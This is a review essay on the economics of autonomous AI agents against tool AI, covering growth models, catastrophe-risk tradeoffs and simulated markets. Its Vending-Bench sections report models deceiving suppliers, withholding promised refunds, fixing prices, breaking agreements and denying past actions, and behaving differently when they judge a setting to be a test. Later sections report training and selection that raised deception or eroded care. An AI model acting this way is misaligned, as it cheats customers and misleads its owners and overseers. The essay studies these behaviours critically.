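In Tool World, only people count as labour. Output Y depends on capital K (such as machines and buildings), technology A and the number of human workers L_H:

$$Y = K^{\alpha}\,(A\,L_H)^{1-\alpha}$$

Here α is the share of output that goes to owners of capital, which Sytsma sets at 0.35. Agent World adds a number of AI agents, L_AI, each doing the work of ω people:

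$$Y = K^{\alpha}\,[A\,(L_H + \omega L_{AI})]^{1-\alpha}$$

Suppose capital and technology stay fixed and capital's share is one third. Doubling effective labour then multiplies output by 2^(2/3), a rise of about 59%. Output less than doubles because twice as many workers share the same machines. Extra people and extra AI agents count equally in the formula, but a country that can't double its population in a few years might double its agents by buying hardware.

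The number of agents is proportional to the stock of computing hardware. Each simulated economy spends between 0.3% and 10% of its output on hardware, and the price falls by 15% a year until it reaches a floor. Starting between 2026 and 2030, each unit of hardware also supports more agents as hardware gets cheaper, which represents agents helping to build and improve other agents. By 2045, a dollar buys about 26 times as much hardware as in 2025, and supports 36 times as many agents if this feedback is at its weakest or about 670 times as many if it is at its strongest.

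Agents enter research too. Technology advances according to

$$\dot{A} = \lambda R A^{\phi}$$

where R is research effort, λ is a constant and φ is about 0.45. Because φ is below 1, technology grows more slowly as it advances unless research effort keeps rising. In Tool World, R consists of human researchers, whom AI tools make 10% to 90% more productive. In Agent World, R also includes agents, each worth between 1 and 20 human researchers.

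### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different combinations of assumptions.

| Economy | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grows faster than Tool World by 3.8 percentage points a year on average, with a median of 2.6. By 2045 its economy is on average 3.55 times as large, according to the study's results table, though the study elsewhere rounds this to three and to nearly four. A few simulations with explosive growth pull the average up. At the two median growth rates, Agent World's economy would be only about 1.65 times as large after twenty years.

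The result depends most on how many agents a unit of hardware can support. Nobody knows this number. Sytsma's range for it spans a factor of 1,000 and is based partly on estimates of how much computation a human brain performs.

Tool World grows faster than Agent World in about 2% of simulations, by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. In these cases, agents are inefficient and short of computing power. The model also lets AI tools help human researchers only in Tool World, so researchers in an Agent World with hardly any agents lack that help. A real economy could use both tools and agents, so these cases are poor evidence that limiting AI to tools speeds up growth.

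The gains are concentrated in simulations where agents make up at least 90% of researchers. According to the study's key findings, the growth advantage there is 25 percentage points or more by 2045, although the figure is 15 or 30 in other passages. Where agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, the advantage is small. Sytsma explains that ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, and only a huge number of AI researchers can overcome this. Partial adoption may therefore capture only a fraction of the benefits, according to the study.

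That conclusion goes too far, because the share of agents in research results from each simulation's assumptions, not from a policy choice. The simulations with a 90% share are also the ones with cheap, plentiful agents, so they don't show what would happen if a country with cheap agents kept half its research jobs for people.

### What safety would have to be worth

Sytsma also calculates that Tool World's other benefits, such as safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 GDP to make up for its lower output. The lower figure is for a very cautious planner, who gives little weight to the few simulations with enormous gains. These figures count output only up to 2045. If the growth gap continued after that, the range would be 2.4 to 7.7 times 2025 GDP.

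These sums are large, but small compared with the losses from a catastrophe. For the least cautious planner in the study, a 10% chance of losing all output from the start until 2045 would cancel Agent World's advantage, even without counting deaths.

Many safety measures would delay agents without ruling them out. In the median simulation, letting agents start to multiply one year earlier is worth about 60% of annual GDP. At that rate, six months of extra safety testing would cost the economy about 30% of a year's output. This loss is an alignment tax from delay, and a delay is closer to the choice developers face than a permanent ban on agents is.

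### Steerable agents belong in Agent World

The study's comparison favours autonomy in several ways. It assumes that people are the only labour in Tool World, so human population limits that economy. Tool World's AI also helps only researchers, who are about 0.5% of the workforce. If tools made every worker 30% more productive, output would rise by about 19% with capital fixed, compared with the 3% that Tool World gains from AI in the simulations. In Agent World, agents are assumed to be perfect substitutes for people, so the economy is never limited by work that only people can do. Sytsma acknowledges that studies of current AI find that people and AI work better together, which is closer to Tool World.

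More importantly for steerability, the study assumes that developers have already solved alignment and that agents cause no large-scale harm, so it compares assistive AI with safe autonomous AI. A purchasing agent that places its own orders, keeps to a spending cap and stops when its owner tells it to would count as labour in Agent World. The 3.8-point gap estimates what autonomy is worth, but it doesn't show whether an owner gains by giving up control.

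The same equations can give a rough idea of how far controlling agents might reduce output. If approvals and rejected work reduced each agent's output by a fifth, an economy where agents do nearly all the work would produce about 13.5% less with the same capital and technology. That loss is substantial, but most of the gain over Tool World would remain in the average simulation.

Control reduces output more if every agent needs a fixed amount of human attention, because population then limits the number of agents. If each person can supervise ten agents, each as productive as a human worker, effective labour can rise at most tenfold. With capital and technology fixed, output can then rise at most 4.5 times, or 20 times with 100 agents per person. An economy could therefore grow a great deal before supervision held it back, but it could sustain explosive growth only if each supervisor handled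 more and more agents.

Higher output also doesn't guarantee higher profit. If many firms can run equally good agents, competition may pass most of the gain to customers, and owners could earn little even as the economy booms.

### Tasks that only people can do

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, reject the assumption that agents can replace people everywhere. In their model, production consists of many tasks, and plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. They call the scarce tasks weak links. For example, a bakery with free, unlimited purchasing still needs ovens.

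If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

The parameter σ measures how easily one task can replace another, and Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. At that value, infinite productivity in all work done at a computer, which they roughly estimate at a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth. At σ = 0.75, it would more than triple output. The calculation leaves out what the displaced workers could produce elsewhere.

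Requiring human approval deliberately creates a weak link. Jones and Tonetti simulate a similar case in which machines can never do 3% of tasks. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, this restriction makes no visible difference to growth for about 75 years, and growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 either way. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes would then explode before 2060 under full automation, but not if people kept the 3%. Keeping a few tasks for people could therefore cost almost no income for decades or an extremely large amount within one generation, depending on how quickly machines improve. The simulation reserves the tasks that are hardest to automate, and reserving work that machines already do cheaply would cost more.

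Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates are shaky because they rely on ChatGPT's answers about how far firms had automated each task in past decades. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Others think the model is too cautious about the future. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, predicts earlier automation and growth of at least 30% by 2040. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

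Human-only tasks also limit AI research itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a ceiling on research capacity when computing power is unlimited:

$$\bar{R} = L\,(1-a)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

L is the number of people and a is the share of research tasks that AI can do. With σ at 0.3 again, reserving a tenth of the tasks for people caps research at about 27 times what they could do alone. Reserving only a hundredth raises the cap to about 720 times. A laboratory that kept human approval for a small part of its research could still speed up greatly, up to a limit.

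Several models differ on which kind of work limits growth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies the bottleneck as the cost of human verification, in which case better tools for checking AI work would raise growth as well as safety. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) points to work on new problems, and predicts gains comparable to those from electricity or computing. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical tasks. If a shortage of electricians limits growth, having people approve an AI system's decisions slows growth less, because faster decisions would only leave more projects waiting for an electrician.

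### Growth against the risk of catastrophe

Weak links may delay AI's benefits but not its dangers. Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that damage to a single link can be very costly, so an AI system that excels only at software could do great harm by helping someone hack the financial system.

An earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), asks how much risk of extinction faster growth could justify. In its simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. Dividing the growth rate by the risk gives a threshold of 10, and society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption. In the United States the ratio is about 6, and it rises as people get richer. If the annual risk is 2%, the threshold drops to 5, so society shouldn't start using AI because the ratio is already higher than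 that.

How long to run the AI at a 1% risk depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, the best choice is to run it for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and carries a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

In a second version, society faces the risk only once, when it adopts the AI. The table gives the largest risk worth taking.

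| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, even infinite consumption justifies little extra risk, because its value to each person has an upper limit. Longer lives justify much more risk, since they offset the loss of life directly.

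The model can also compare a fast, uncontrolled system with a slower, steerable one. Suppose γ is 2, the steerable system is safe and gives 10% growth, and the uncontrolled one immediately gives infinite consumption. Society should still choose the steerable system if the uncontrolled one carries more than about a 2.4% risk of extinction. However, this comparison covers only social returns, not private ones.

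*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how fast an economy should adopt a new technology that might be harmful. Each industry can keep its old technology or switch to the new one, which improves faster. If a disaster reveals that the new technology is harmful, some industries can't switch back. Waiting has value because each year without a disaster makes a future disaster seem less likely.

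The chance of getting stuck matters a great deal. Suppose the new technology produces 20% more than the old one, and there is a 2% chance of disaster in the coming year. After a disaster, the harm is twice what the new technology produces. Future output counts for 8% less each year, and the old and new technologies improve by 2% and 4% a year. An industry that gets stuck then loses about 47 times the old technology's current annual output. If η is the chance of getting stuck, switching is worthwhile when

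$$0.2 > 0.02 \times 47 \times \eta$$

or when η is below about 21%. If the industry can always switch back, it should adopt the new technology immediately. Steerability has the same effect if it lets owners withdraw or correct a system after discovering a problem, so it can bring forward the gains from AI as well as reduce the losses.

Faster improvement can be a reason to wait. If the new technology improved by 6% a year instead of 4%, the highest acceptable chance of getting stuck would fall to about 13%, because the harm would grow faster too. Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the damage, much as owners in Pinter's model install too much AI. Taxes tailored to each industry could correct this. If governments can't set such taxes, they may do better to keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough.

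In the model, society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how many industries adopt the technology. If people learn mainly by using AI, early use in industries that can easily switch back would be more valuable than it is in the model.

### Whether output is the right measure

These models mostly treat more output as a benefit and calculate how much risk it justifies. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, reject that starting point. They belong to the post-growth school, which holds that rich countries should stop pursuing GDP growth because production uses energy and materials, and extra income adds little to well-being once people have met their needs. In AI terms, GDP is a proxy that omits much of what people value.

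They would replace maximization with satisficing, which here means meeting minimum standards for several goals at once, such as health, education and a stable climate, without pushing any one goal to an extreme. They also prefer tool AI to agents because they believe tools extend what people can do while agents replace them. Someone who shares these values could accept every number in the RAND study and still choose Tool World.

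O'Neill and colleagues also argue that AI developed in an economy devoted to endless growth would learn to pursue growth, possibly at humanity's expense. This argument is less convincing, because developers train models on text, tasks and human ratings, and a company's desire for profit doesn't automatically become its model's goal.

Their proposals include caps on resource use, public or non-profit ownership of leading laboratories, and treating AI as a global commons. They expect competition for profit to work against safety, as does plex, so their case for bounded AI depends on changing what the market rewards.

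## Simulated businesses and markets

In a simulation, researchers write the rules, so they can easily change what a market rewards and see what AI agents do to make money. The best-known example is Vending-Bench 2, from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents. A model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them, stocks the machine, sets prices and answers emails. Some suppliers are dishonest, some deliveries never arrive, and customers ask for refunds. According to Epoch AI, which republishes the results, a model's score is its bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, a single run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

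Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the benchmark's prompt tells the model to "do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance" over the year and sets no rules of conduct. The model is far from an unbounded optimizer, because it runs one small business until a fixed end date. The benchmark can show what happens when a model sets few limits on its own conduct, but not what an owner gains by being able to steer it, because nobody redirects or corrects the model during the year.

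In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location, each with the goal of earning more than the others. They can email one another, trade goods and send money. Each is told that its rivals are AI agents, but not which models they are. Balances from the two versions aren't comparable, because rivals in the Arena push prices down.

### The results of 2026

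In February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 set a single-player record with an average balance of $8,017.59, beating Gemini 3's $5,478.16. According to Claude World, it promised a customer a $3.50 refund for an expired Snickers bar, then decided not to send the money. Its review of the year listed "refund avoidance" as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. It also falsely told one supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, and got 40% off.

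In the Arena, Opus 4.6 persuaded all three of its rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. When one of them ran out of stock, it sold that rival goods at markups of 22% to 75%. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and, as Futurism reported, denied doing so several simulated months later.

Its successor, Opus 4.7, behaved similarly and lost in the Arena to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both models received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items. GPT-5.5 paid all of them, while Opus 4.7 paid none. When haggling with suppliers, Opus 4.7 invented quotes from their competitors, while GPT-5.5 cited real prices. GPT-5.5 joined some price cartels, but it won without lying to suppliers or cheating customers.

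Opus 4.8 followed in May. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model showed none of the deception or power-seeking of earlier Claude models. It still fixed prices, but less than they did. In one run it agreed on prices with its rivals and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It earned much less than previous Opus and Sonnet models in the single-player game and lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena.

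Many of Opus 4.8's mistakes were basic. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had. In one run it paid them more than $9,000 for a "membership", more than Opus 4.6 had made in an average year. It accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and it often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, it priced Coke well above its competitors' prices and refused to lower the price when sales stopped, citing "premium positioning".

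Claude Fable 5 followed in June and earned less despite colluding more. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in five Arena runs it was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also lied to a supplier about a cheaper offer and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. It finished behind both other models. In the single-player game, it did worse than Opus 4.7, then the record holder, at every reasoning setting Andon Labs tried.

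Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model decides what to refuse by how easily someone could detect the offence rather than how much harm it does. That would worry an owner who hoped to rely on the model's own sense of limits, because losses from misconduct that nobody detects early are often the largest.

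Opus 5 set the single-player record in July, averaging $11,181.87 over five runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) places this record in the competitive version, the Arena, but Opus 5 came second there. TechFeed gives final Arena balances of about $7,400 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

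In that contest, all three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out at a profit within days. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation and matched the cut, and Sol then asked the management to punish Opus 5. Opus 5 later offered a truce while planning in its private reasoning to keep undercutting its rivals on the most profitable products. It also began wholesaling without being told to, offering rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

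Across all the runs, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. The breaches happened in the Arena, so they can't explain the $11,182 that Opus 5 earned when it had no competitors to deceive.

| Arena contest | Order by money earned | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 against Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 paid all refunds and joined some cartels; Opus 4.7 paid none and invented quotes |
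| June 2026 | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 | Fable 5 proposed every cartel; Opus 4.8 accepted; GPT-5.5 refused |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5, Kimi K3 | Sol broke 2 agreements, Opus 5 broke 11 and Kimi K3 broke 1 |

A model doesn't have to be the most ruthless in the market to earn the most. GPT-5.5 won both of its contests here and behaved better than the models it beat. Sol is a weaker example for people who expect honesty to pay, because it opened with a double-cross.

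### Whether the misconduct made the money

Rankings alone can't show how much misconduct earns, because an honest winner might have earned even more by cheating. For refunds, a rough estimate is possible. TechRepublic reports that Sol paid customers $655 in refunds across six Arena runs and Opus 5 paid $8.54. Sol's refunds averaged about $109 a run, or 1.5% of its final balance. Opus 5 paid almost no refunds and still finished about $400 behind Sol.

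Lying to suppliers could be worth much more. Suppose a drink costs $1.50 wholesale and sells for $2.50. A 40% wholesale discount raises the profit per drink from $1 to $1.60. But a truthful buyer can also haggle, compare real quotes and order in bulk, and nobody has measured how much of Opus 4.6's discount came from the lie.

The closest thing to an experiment on this question comes from Anthropic, which developed the models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that Opus 4.7 was trained in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and that this training unintentionally contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic left the training out of Opus 4.8, which engaged in less misconduct but was also less successful in business because it fell for more scams and struck worse deals.

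This is an alignment tax, because Anthropic's remedy for dishonesty reduced the model's ability to earn money. But it doesn't show that dishonesty had produced the earnings, because the same training had taught the model both to spot swindlers and to lie to suppliers, and Anthropic removed both lessons together. Falling for scams, leaving the machine empty and overpricing Coke are failures of competence. Haggling is the only item on the list where honesty might have reduced profits. Anthropic said that it was working on training that would improve business ability while keeping good conduct. Opus 5 regained the lost profits two months later, but its behaviour in the Arena suggests that it did not keep the good conduct.

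Another comparison points even more directly to competence, because it varied a setting unrelated to ethics. When Andon Labs reran Opus 4.8 at a lower reasoning setting, the model earned much more, though still less than Opus 4.7. At the highest setting, it had used about five times as many reasoning tokens, so it filled its context window more often and had to condense its notes more than twice as many times. The most likely explanation for its lower earnings at that setting is that it forgot things.

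Models could also earn much more by honest means. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI, and Opus 5's record is 18% of that. While models are this far below the estimate, differences in stock control and bargaining can easily hide the effect of misconduct on profit. This may change as models approach the limit, because they will have fewer honest ways left to increase their profit.

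The small number of runs is also a problem. Suppose a model's balance varies between runs with a standard deviation of $2,000 (an invented figure). The six-run averages of two equally good models would then differ by more than $400 nearly three-quarters of the time. Reliably detecting a true difference of $400 would take about 390 runs of each model. Even the evidence on conduct is thin. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that large would appear about 10% of the time.

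The models also often identify the setting as a simulation. Opus 4.6 referred to "in-game time", and Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". A person who bluffs at poker may be scrupulous at work, and a model might likewise behave better in a real shop than in a benchmark it treats as a game. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, replies that nobody has shown that AI models separate games from reality as reliably as people do.

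Awareness of testing could also have the opposite effect, making a model behave well because it expects to be graded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that recent models more often say they may be in a test. This awareness may have a limited effect, since Opus 4.8's behaviour changed only modestly when Anthropic suppressed its internal signals of being tested. However, that finding comes from safety audits rather than from a simulated year of selling drinks.

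The most serious weakness for the economic question is that these markets impose almost no penalty for misconduct. An agent in the July Arena could report a rival to the management, but every report got the same automatic reply and no action followed. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens because it could see no clear penalty. It was right, since customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest item and a seller with a bad reputation loses little. A one in ten chance of a $1,100 fine would have offset the $109 a model saves by withholding refunds.

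There are signs that penalties would change what the models do. Opus 4.8 declined one invitation to collude because it was "risky and probably against the rules", and Andon Labs found that when this model refused to do something unethical, it seemed to be avoiding the consequences rather than objecting on principle. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had refused to collude because integrity mattered more than short-term gains. The missing penalties matter more if a model avoids misconduct only when it expects punishment.

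A better test would hold the model constant and change only the rules. One group of runs would use the present prompt, and another would add a few limits, such as a ban on false statements to suppliers and a requirement to pay all valid refunds. Such instructions can work, as in a test of AI managers cited by TechRepublic, where a plain instruction against coercion reduced the worst behaviour of every model. With a few hundred runs of each version, the difference in final balance would directly measure what the limits cost in this market.

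### Price-fixing in the laboratory

Unlike the other misconduct, collusion clearly can make money, but Sol's price floor shows why it is fragile. Suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day from three sellers who each pay $1.50 a bottle. At an agreed price of $2.15, each sells 30 and makes $19.50 a day. If one charges $2.14 and customers always choose the cheapest, it sells all 90 and makes $57.60, and the others make nothing. Its rivals will soon match the lower price, and after several rounds of undercutting, all three may earn close to zero. A cartel lasts only if each member expects to lose more from the price war than it gains from a day of undercutting.

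Software can learn to collude on prices without being instructed to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had simple learning programs repeatedly set prices against each other. The programs could see past prices but could not communicate. They learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and to answer a price cut with a temporary price war before returning to the higher price. But they needed a very long period of trial and error, which would be expensive in a real shop.

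Language models don't need such training on the task beforehand. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pairs of GPT-4 agents to price competing products to maximize long-run profit. Each agent saw past prices and profits and could write notes to guide its later decisions. Prices quickly settled above the competitive level, although no prompt mentioned collusion.

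The wording of the prompt had a large effect on prices. With one version, prices came close to what a monopolist would charge. With another, which reminded the agents that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. Agents given the first prompt expressed more concern in their notes about setting off a price war, which may be one reason for the difference. Neither prompt would look suspicious to a business owner or a regulator. *Prompt optimization enables stable algorithmic collusion in LLM agents* (Tian, 2026) reports a related result. A language model wrote strategic advice for two pricing agents, and the agents used it to coordinate their prices.

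None of the limits on the bakery's purchasing system would prevent this collusion, because an agent can keep prices high while staying within a spending cap, a thirty-day horizon and a list of approved partners. The owner could limit how the agent sets prices, for example by capping the markup or making it ignore what rivals charge, but she would usually give up profit. Collusion is therefore the clearest case in these experiments where a limit raises social return but lowers private return. A firm has little reason to adopt such a limit without a credible threat of fines or lawsuits.

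The same experiments provide some support for the view that unbounded systems will disappoint their owners. Sol's cartel collapsed immediately. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and a larger share of them were about coordination, but it came last. Organizing a cartel takes effort that a seller could put into stocking its machine, and its partners are no more trustworthy than it is.

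### Training models to win customers

The vending models' behavior was already set before they entered the market. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when developers train models on competitive success itself. Small language models wrote rival sales pitches, campaign speeches or social media posts, and other language models, acting as the audience, chose the ones they preferred. El and Zou then trained the writers on the winning texts and compared them with the original models.

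| What the model wrote | Competitive gain | Rise in misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Campaign speeches | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media posts | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

Training made the models less likely to follow their instructions to be truthful and stick to the facts they were given. This supports plex's prediction that commercial pressure will weaken limits without anyone deciding to remove them. But the increases are relative, so if disinformation was rare before training, it would still be uncommon after a 188.6% rise.

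Whether a seller should want the trained model depends on how much a deceived customer costs. Suppose 10% of the original model's sales relied on a deceptive pitch, so training raises the figure to 11.4%. For every 100 sales before training, the seller now makes 106.3, and about 12.1 of them involve deception instead of 10. The extra 6.3 sales are worth having unless each additional deceived customer costs the seller about three times the profit on an ordinary sale. A refund alone probably wouldn't cost that much, but a refund, a bad review and the loss of a regular customer easily might. El and Zou's audiences never received the product, so they could not complain about it.

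The results also don't show that the deception caused the sales. Training may have made the pitches livelier as well as less truthful, and the audience may have responded to the liveliness. Skill and dishonesty grew together in El and Zou's models, as they did in the vending models, so their effects are hard to separate.

Agents can drift in a similar way without any change to the underlying model. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for contracts, reflected on the outcome and rewrote their own instructions. They came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. Clients awarded the work based on the bids. Clients who checked past work, or paid only on delivery, would have given the agents a reason to represent their abilities accurately.

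### Selection without any intention

An agent can compete without information about what the market rewards. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built a market of 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a model's behaviour. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong.

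One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer and charged nothing for tokens. The other charged one unit for each token an agent wrote and nothing for wrong answers. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. The researchers then picked one of the five most profitable survivors, had Sonnet 4.6 rewrite its prompt with some variation, and gave the new prompt to a replacement. Neither the agents nor Sonnet 4.6 knew the payment rule, the agents' results or that agents could go bankrupt, so the agents had no basis for scheming.

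Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times. They also ran a neutral version with no money, in which they replaced two agents at random each round.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The market that charged for tokens ruined accuracy without ever rewarding wrong answers. Sonnet 4.6 does long multiplication better when it writes out the steps, so agents that saved tokens also made more mistakes. Among all 1,751 agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82. Surviving prompts from the market with fines contain phrases like "Double-check your calculations", while those from the market with token charges contain "Silence is mandatory".

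Accuracy also rose in the neutral version, which had no market, from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but Sonnet 4.6 may tend to write more careful prompts when asked to vary one. If so, selection accounts for only part of the improvement in the market with fines, and the fall to 10% in the market with token charges is more striking because selection had to overcome this tendency.

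Earlier experiments often lacked a neutral version for comparison. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), agents played a giving game over ten generations, and the better-off half survived each one. Cooperation grew among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those running GPT-4o. The result suggests that competition can favour cooperative agents or drive them out, depending on the model. But Pilgrim and colleagues point out that, without a neutral version, the agents' strategies may have drifted for reasons unrelated to success.

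Selection was so harsh because of the payment rules. In the market with fines, an agent breaks even at 80% accuracy. At the initial accuracy of 37%, it loses an average of 215 units a round and goes bankrupt within about five rounds. In the market with token charges, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens an answer. A careful agent that writes 443 tokens an answer loses 343 units a round and goes bankrupt after three rounds, however good its answers are. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder.

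People who expect competition to strip away safeguards can cite this market as a small example, since the model stopped taking care when care used up tokens and nobody paid for it. People who disagree can cite the market with fines, where the same model under the same pressure became more reliable. The two markets differ in who bears the cost of a mistake. Pilgrim and colleagues note that most real AI systems run on paid tokens and that nobody checks the results in some kinds of work, so conditions like those of the token market are not hard to find.

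They did not test a market with both fines and token charges, which would be closer to an ordinary business, but their averages give a rough idea of what might happen in one. A careful agent (94% accurate, 443 tokens) would lose 473 units a round to token charges and 500-unit fines, while a careless one (10% accurate, 160 tokens) would lose 610. If each answer earned 540 units instead of 100, the careful agent would gain 67 units a round and the careless one would lose 70, so carefulness should spread.

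With token charges, and if the customer notices every mistake, the careful agent stays ahead as long as the fine for a mistake exceeds about 337 units. If she checks only one answer in ten, the fine for each mistake she finds has to exceed about 3,370 units, more than three times the money an agent starts with.

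## Experiments on what limits and human oversight cost

The vending-machine contests compared different models, so they could not isolate the effect of a limit on performance. Training experiments come closer because researchers can give the same tests to a model before and after restricting it. Researchers measure the effect of having a person check the system's work separately, by giving the same tasks to people, to AI systems and to the two together.

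### Training that made models worth more

GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020, had learned to predict the next word on web pages. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to help train it to do what users ask instead. The contractors first wrote examples of good answers, which the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings to build a reward model and trained GPT-3 against it by reinforcement learning to produce InstructGPT.

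Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. On tasks where the answer should have used only the information supplied, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

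A model with a hundredth of the parameters is much cheaper to run, so making the model easier to steer both improved performance and lowered cost. The contractors weren't paying customers, but most of their prompts came from users of OpenAI's service. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had.

The same experiment produced an early measurement of the alignment tax. After training, the model did worse on some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Much of this loss came from the training recipe and was avoidable. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training data into the new training, and contractors liked the answers just as much.

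*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) reports that whether training on human feedback reduced a model's performance depended on the model's size. Small models did worse on a wide range of tests after the training. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on tests with no worked examples and equally well on tests with a few, which suggests that the training mostly made existing abilities easier to use. The training also improved programming in models already specialized in code.

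Harmlessness was harder to combine with the rest. A reward model trained mainly to recognize helpful answers did much worse than chance at picking out harmless ones, and the reverse was also true. Training on both kinds of judgment worked, and did so better in larger models. But refusing instructions is a different limit from following them, because refusal withholds something, whereas following instructions gives the model's owner more of what she asks for. Most later measurements of the alignment tax concern refusal.

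### What refusal training costs

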